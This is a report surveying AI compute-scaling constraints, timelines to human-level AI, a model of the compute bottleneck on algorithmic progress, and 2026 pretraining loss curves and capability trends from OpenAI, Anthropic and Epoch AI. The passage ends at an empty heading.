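
| Limit | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
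|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer for each batch | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

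Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that power is estimated to allow if training is spread across several sites, so "feasible" here means that the central estimates allow it. At the bottom of that range, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and compute would have grown about 2.7-fold a year since 2024.

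### Later projections

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the trends to money and capabilities. It forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on computers that cost about $200 billion. It also argues that once performance on a task begins to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. The resulting forecast of capabilities is a minimum, because it leaves out tasks on which AI had not yet improved, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 suggest that this minimum was too low.

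Epoch AI found no single compelling reason why progress would stop before 2030, but it named the most credible reasons the trends could break. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips or energy could run short. AI could also take over much of AI research, which might speed progress up.

With the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI then forecast how much power the largest runs would demand. More compute raises the demand, while more efficient chips and longer runs reduce it:

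**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)**

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, energy efficiency by 40% and the length of training runs by 15%, the power needed grows about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated annual growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold, which would bring the largest training run to between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they were least sure about the upper end of the range.

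In April 2025, Epoch AI made another projection, based on records of AI supercomputers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the supercomputers' performance had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while their cost and electricity needs had doubled each year. If those trends continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI thought developers could probably find the chips and the money but was less sure about the electricity.

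The power figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because the same organisation produced all of them by extending related trends.

In November, Epoch AI (2026) still wrote that its trends, including the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, "appear set to continue through 2030". But its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger computers take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. A data centre of more than a gigawatt typically takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. If compute grows fourfold a year, it rises tenfold every 20 months, so developers would have to order the next computer, and perhaps the one after it, before they knew whether the last had been worth the investment.

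The length of training runs is another problem. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Lengthening runs has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold unless developers added chips faster.

### From feasible to likely

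Even if all of this is right, the 2030 run might never happen, because investors would have to fund it. Epoch AI acknowledged this in 2024 and didn't analyze what investors would decide, but it gave a reason they might pay. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a fraction of their work might justify trillions of dollars of investment. *AI in 2030* added that leading developers' revenue was tripling every year and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more before 2030.

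Financing is the least secure part of the case. Investors fund larger runs because they expect better models, and the revenue forecast assumes that those models arrive and that customers want them. One disappointing generation of models could therefore reduce both investment and revenue. Training costs are also growing faster than revenue. They are rising 3.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's November figures, compared with about 2.5-fold in the 2024 analysis.

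Epoch AI's assumptions about chip output and quality imply that the computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9- and 2.9-fold a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within that range.

The share of the world's computing capacity that one training run can use is a harder constraint. *AI in 2030* expects total capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year while the largest run grows at least fourfold. That was possible in 2025 because a leading run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. After five years at those rates, a run of the same length would need about 40%, the top of the range Epoch AI had assumed for one developer. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share by adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI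 expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2025 that was above the trend of fourfold annual growth, but by November 2026 the trend had reached about 10^27 FLOP. A developer may have completed a run that large without announcing it.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

The AI Futures Project also expects rapid progress, but its forecast depends much less on compute in 2030. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's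 best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

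The forecasters also tried several simple extrapolations. A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, reaches the superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. These extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation. The full model includes it and gives February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7-fold figure. But much of this evidence comes from one company, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors.

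Their dates have also moved a great deal. At the end of December 2025, the group pushed its forecasts back. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a new date of "around 2030" (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*). By April 2026, he had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

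In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they relied less on METR's time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but forecasts that change this easily could lengthen again.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the November update and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

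Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026, has moved in the same direction. In January he thought AGI was five to ten years away and said that current systems were "nowhere near" it. By late May he said "2030 plus or minus a year". *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) mocked the change and sided with his January view. In October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

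*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) attributes part of this confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that Hassabis meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts.

In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis says that scaling still brings results, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start". He thinks AGI needs more than scaling, including continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and more consistency. He also sets a high standard for AGI. One test he proposes, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive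 general relativity.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a lower standard for the first milestone. His "minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he saw a 50% chance of it by 2028. He expected full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis's October forecast is therefore considerably bolder than Legg's, although the dates are similar. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI.

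In August, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviewed the year's evidence and found it less decisive than it first looked. Models still struggled with complex real-world work, and the best attempts to measure this were rather odd experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

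## The view that compute and institutions will set the pace

AI progress could also slow even while scaling still works, if the things it depends on grow more slowly. Some researchers argue that capabilities can improve only as fast as developers add compute. Others expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will take much longer to change how they work, so most of the effects will come late.

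### Why better algorithms may need more compute

The clearest version of the compute argument is a short mathematical model from November 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They start from two trends: METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments also grew exponentially.

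In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Developers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute for experiments would make smaller and smaller percentage gains.

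Efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing too. If efficiency gets ahead, new ideas become harder to find and its growth slows. If it falls behind, its growth picks up again. Within months, at recent rates, it comes close to a fixed multiple, *r*, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then:

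**growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute**

The 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs, and *r* is the indirect effect of better methods. The number *s* measures how strongly the time horizon responds to either. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same methods, lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. They infer that *s* is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. If *s* had been falling, growth in time horizons would have slowed while compute kept growing at the same rate.

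Growth rates in the formula are logarithmic, so they count doublings. If compute growth falls from fourfold a year to twofold, it falls from two doublings a year to one, and the growth rate halves. The growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. After three years, a developer whose models could do one-hour tasks at the start would have models that do tasks of about six hours instead of about 35, even though its compute had doubled every year.

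In this model, better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute slows.

### How good the evidence is

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that come in several sizes. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so any difference in time horizon should come from compute. They estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

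If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points had an R² of 0.906, meaning that it explained about 91% of the variation left after each family and benchmark had its own starting level. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the small models far more text per parameter than the large ones. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

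This is decent support for a power law across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two model families decisive. The slope is also uncertain. They used it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

A larger gap is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can show that more training compute lengthens the time horizon, but not that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows. That second claim is the more surprising half of the argument, and the evidence for it is mostly that compute and time horizons grew steadily over the same years, when research staff and investment were also growing.

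The researchers based their forecasts on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then first complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

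The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after compute growth has slowed. It would be longer still if returns to compute were diminishing. A slightly curved line fits the Llama and Qwen data better than a straight one, with an R² of 0.972, and it increases the projected delay for week-long tasks at 50% success from two years to seven.

By the same logic, a slowdown does not delay milestones that developers reach before it starts, and in 2026 time horizons grew faster than the old trend predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In January she had guessed 24 hours, and by February Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12.

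A month of work is about 160 hours, a little under four doublings from the 12-hour estimate. At seven months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would bring the date forward to spring 2027. The 12-hour estimate is very rough, but 2033 now looks late for month-long tasks unless compute growth slows much sooner than OpenAI projected. The formula could still be right, since nobody can test it properly until compute growth slows.

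In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring, because the forecast formula relies on growth rates. The time horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move a forecast date by about eight months if time horizons double every seven months, and by about 17 months if they double every 14.

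*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports the more awkward result, based on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, yet the formula treats them as equal because both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to 2025 may have required unusually little compute, in which case the same compute would produce less growth on longer tasks. However, the rapid gains of 2026 came on those longer tasks, so any such effect has not been large enough to stop them.

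### The assumption about research labour

The model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour does not. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips. The model therefore can't be evidence against such a singularity, and Whitfill and colleagues say it would stop being accurate if one began.

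They also tried a version that includes human researchers. Earlier estimates for OpenAI suggest that labour counts for about two-thirds of the input to new algorithms and experimental compute for one-third. In this version, halving compute growth would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version. The difference is small because larger training runs also help directly, and because OpenAI's staff had been growing by only 1.6 times a year, far more slowly than its compute.

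That calculation counts only people. Using the same estimates, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents could conceivably supply the labour. The agents would also need chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that labour does matter. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If compute were the only constraint on their work, few would offer that much of it for more help with coding. The answers are hypothetical, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed without faster compute growth also suggests that labour matters. However, METR's *Independent Assessment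 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Longer waits for larger computers

If the compute argument is right, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on when compute growth slows. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who made Epoch AI's argument about construction times in September 2025, estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

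| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
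| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A sufficiently confident investor could order everything at once and wait only for the slowest part. Edelman and Ho think this is very unlikely because nobody knows what the returns will be. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next, so longer waits delay each decision.

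OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer waits between expansions to delay this until about 2035. Adding a year once for each tenfold increase would explain less than two years of that delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating as the company grows, so the date depends heavily on how investors behave between expansions.

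Edelman and Ho list several ways they could be wrong. Investors might not have to wait for a model's sales if benchmarks became better at predicting its economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could speed up construction. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size. The effect had not yet appeared in OpenAI's budget for 2026, in which the company planned to triple its spending on compute.

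A slowdown in total compute might also take time to reach the largest training runs. Edelman and Ho think developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. Whitfill and colleagues assume, in one version of their forecast, that training gets only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which leaves room to increase its share. But this would leave less compute for experiments, which in Whitfill and colleagues' model slows later algorithmic progress.

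Reinforcement learning has less room to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at its current pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

### How quickly organisations can change

Even if none of these limits slowed progress in the models, AI could still take a long time to affect the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread as other technologies have, with adoption lagging well behind invention. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

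Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will.

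They disagree with the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by treating slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They also disagree with people who use the obstacles as a reason to leave existing institutions unchanged. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

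In medicine, for instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Kapoor and colleagues want to know which parts of drug testing could safely become faster, such as by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. On this view, institutions set the pace, but governments and professions can change that pace.

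Their one doubt about capabilities is the "growing chasm" they see between tasks where a program can check the answer and open-ended ones. This matters for forecasts of runaway progress because research includes a lot of open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI research papers that frontier agents wrote.

METR's latest results support both halves of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needed judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had found earlier that agents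 do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require running the same open-ended tests on successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. A few failures on difficult assignments also provide little evidence about how long the gap will last.

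The claim about slow adoption also has opponents. In a podcast about AI in 2040, Edelman and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, discussed a forecast of 10% annual economic growth by 2035. The conversation includes the view that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks have not yet appeared. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. Millions of people can start using a chatbot within months, but a hospital that wants AI to change how it treats patients has to retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Rapid growth in users is therefore weak evidence against Kapoor and colleagues, while rapid growth in output per worker in medicine or law would be much stronger evidence.

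Their argument is least convincing for AI companies, which don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent write code and whose staff are quick to try new tools. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double the month before. If slow institutions hold back most of the economy but not AI research, capabilities could move far ahead of their use elsewhere. Developers would then depend on investors' patience for longer.

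## What models trained in 2025 and 2026 show about returns

In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced models, although growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a wall". Outsiders had little way to check because developers rarely published their pretraining losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its losses and proposed basing limits on them. Anthropic responded by releasing its loss curve on 4 December.

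### Nearly three flat years, then a steep fall

OpenAI gives losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家, which reported on Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Date | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
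| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| First model to solve open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

GPT-4 cut the loss by about 8%. GPT-4o cut it by less than 1% more, and Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had about the same loss as GPT-4. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and continued to fall through GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026.

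The fall to 0.76 shows that the floor for the loss is well below 0.9, although the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have suggested that the loss was already close to it. The flat stretch mostly reflects OpenAI's focus on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which produced nearly all its progress in those years. GPT-4.5 was the one large exception.

GPT-4.5 is still a problem for defenders of scaling. Its loss was about 4% lower than GPT-4's. Under the 2020 scaling exponent, a drop that size takes only about twice the compute, and OpenAI probably used much more. The shortfall could mean that the scaling law was failing, that the lowest achievable loss is high enough to matter, or that the two models' losses are not quite comparable. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI published the losses but not the compute used.

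By the same arithmetic, the 2026 improvement from 0.904 to 0.76 would take (0.904 ÷ 0.76)^20, or about 32 times the compute, assuming the 2020 exponent, no floor and unchanged methods. A floor would raise that number. The estimate is rough because the exponent comes from different text. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Its explanation does not separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

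### Whether the curve is an artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has little held-out data.

A change of tokenizer may distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the file as well as before would then have about 5% higher loss per token, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the curve understates progress in the seemingly flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the switch can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that cuts text into more tokens.

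Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead:

**bits per byte = (loss ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)**

This divides the total error by the size of the file, which is the same for every tokenizer.

A small test set makes each score less precise, but random error would raise some scores and lower others, so it is unlikely to produce a decline across several successive models.

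The choice of test text is a more serious problem. The test set is OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, could score better without improving at anything else. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, saying that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Companies have since put great effort into coding, and some of the 2026 drop may reflect that.

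Microsoft's result partly answers this objection. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4.5. Microsoft is unlikely to have trained on OpenAI's private code, so a model can probably get a low score without training on it. But Microsoft may have trained on a great deal of other code.

Anthropic's curve is better evidence because it comes from another company's models, so a quirk of OpenAI's test set would not produce the improvement it shows. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

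### Equal loss, unequal ability

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* summarises a different objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. In its reply, Anthropic compares loss with AECI, its own capability index, to test how informative loss is. The last column below adds scores from the public index, which Epoch AI calculates separately.

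| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pretrained models. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning then raised o1's score to more than 15 points above GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, but it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and below both o1 and o3.

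Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people measure its rivals, but the public scores differ from Anthropic's by only a few points. The gaps between models are also larger than the uncertainty in their scores. For example, GPT-4o scores between 118 and 131 on the public index, and o1 scores between 140 and 144.

OpenAI agrees that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering loss, but disagrees about where the ability comes from. In its account, pretraining creates abilities that later training only draws out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, which led OpenAI to develop the training that produced its reasoning models. If this account is right, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were partly a delayed result of GPT-4's pretraining and would eventually run out without a better base model. The losses fit this account, but they also fit one in which reinforcement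 learning adds new abilities. To tell which is right, a developer would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of different strengths.

### How robust the acceleration of 2024 is

Capability growth sped up while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, when the growth rate rose by 90%. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

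The acceleration looks even more abrupt in the raw scores. The best score rose by about 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 20 points in the 14 months to GPT-5. But GPT-4 was itself a large leap, so starting from it exaggerates the contrast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more carefully. It compared how well eight curves predicted four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The study fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked its predictions against later ones, then added the next result and repeated. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead, so a curve that merely happened to fit past results would score worse.

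Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The broad result held whether Epoch AI counted every record-setting model or only the main numbered releases. Other upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much.

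The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which may explain the result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

All three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. The analysis also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies began using more compute for inference during the same months. This matters for Ord's argument about the recurring cost of inference.

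### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

The public index shows no second acceleration in the first half of 2026. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the best score rose by nearly 18 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rise of about 15 points a year since GPT-5. Given the error range on Fable 5's score, the rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so growth may have slowed slightly or not at all.

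Anthropic's models appeared to improve faster on the company's own index, AECI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted in spring that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two on that index. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on the public index, but those estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, with Anthropic catching up after a period of lagging, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was within about a point of the older trend.

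By November the evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic was stronger. Using benchmark scores for unreleased models, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to defend.

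The low end of METR's range would still be a fairly modest change, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the work properly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback but defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

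Time horizons can't settle the question. Lee gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure, from February 2026, was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, a model two months older. But its error range is so wide that the jump could be due to chance, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Todd found that at an 80% success rate, the same model was on trend or slightly below it.

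The wide range weakens claims that progress is accelerating much more than claims that it is continuing. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about 5.4 hours by February. The bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is close to that old trend.

### What the newest models can do

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year before it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions then began to appear one after another in a single discussion thread at the company, including answers to questions that staff with a background in mathematics had long thought about. In October, the company released the hundreds of AI-written papers that Marcus responded to.

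OpenAI says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once losses fell below 0.8. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in the spring. Mythos Preview, which appeared just two months after Claude Opus 4.6, had what Todd calls "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities".

Agents also improved at practical work. Todd considered Opus 4.6 clearly better at real-world tasks than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. This is one observer's impression, so it is weaker evidence than the mathematics results, but it covers work that most benchmarks leave out.

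This evidence does not prove that lower loss caused the new abilities. Zvi accepts OpenAI's account of the mathematics results but points out that everything about the models improves over time, so loss would fall as mathematical ability rose even if one did not cause the other. OpenAI also concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about predictions of this kind still applies, even though the abilities appeared.

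### How the sceptics' predictions fared

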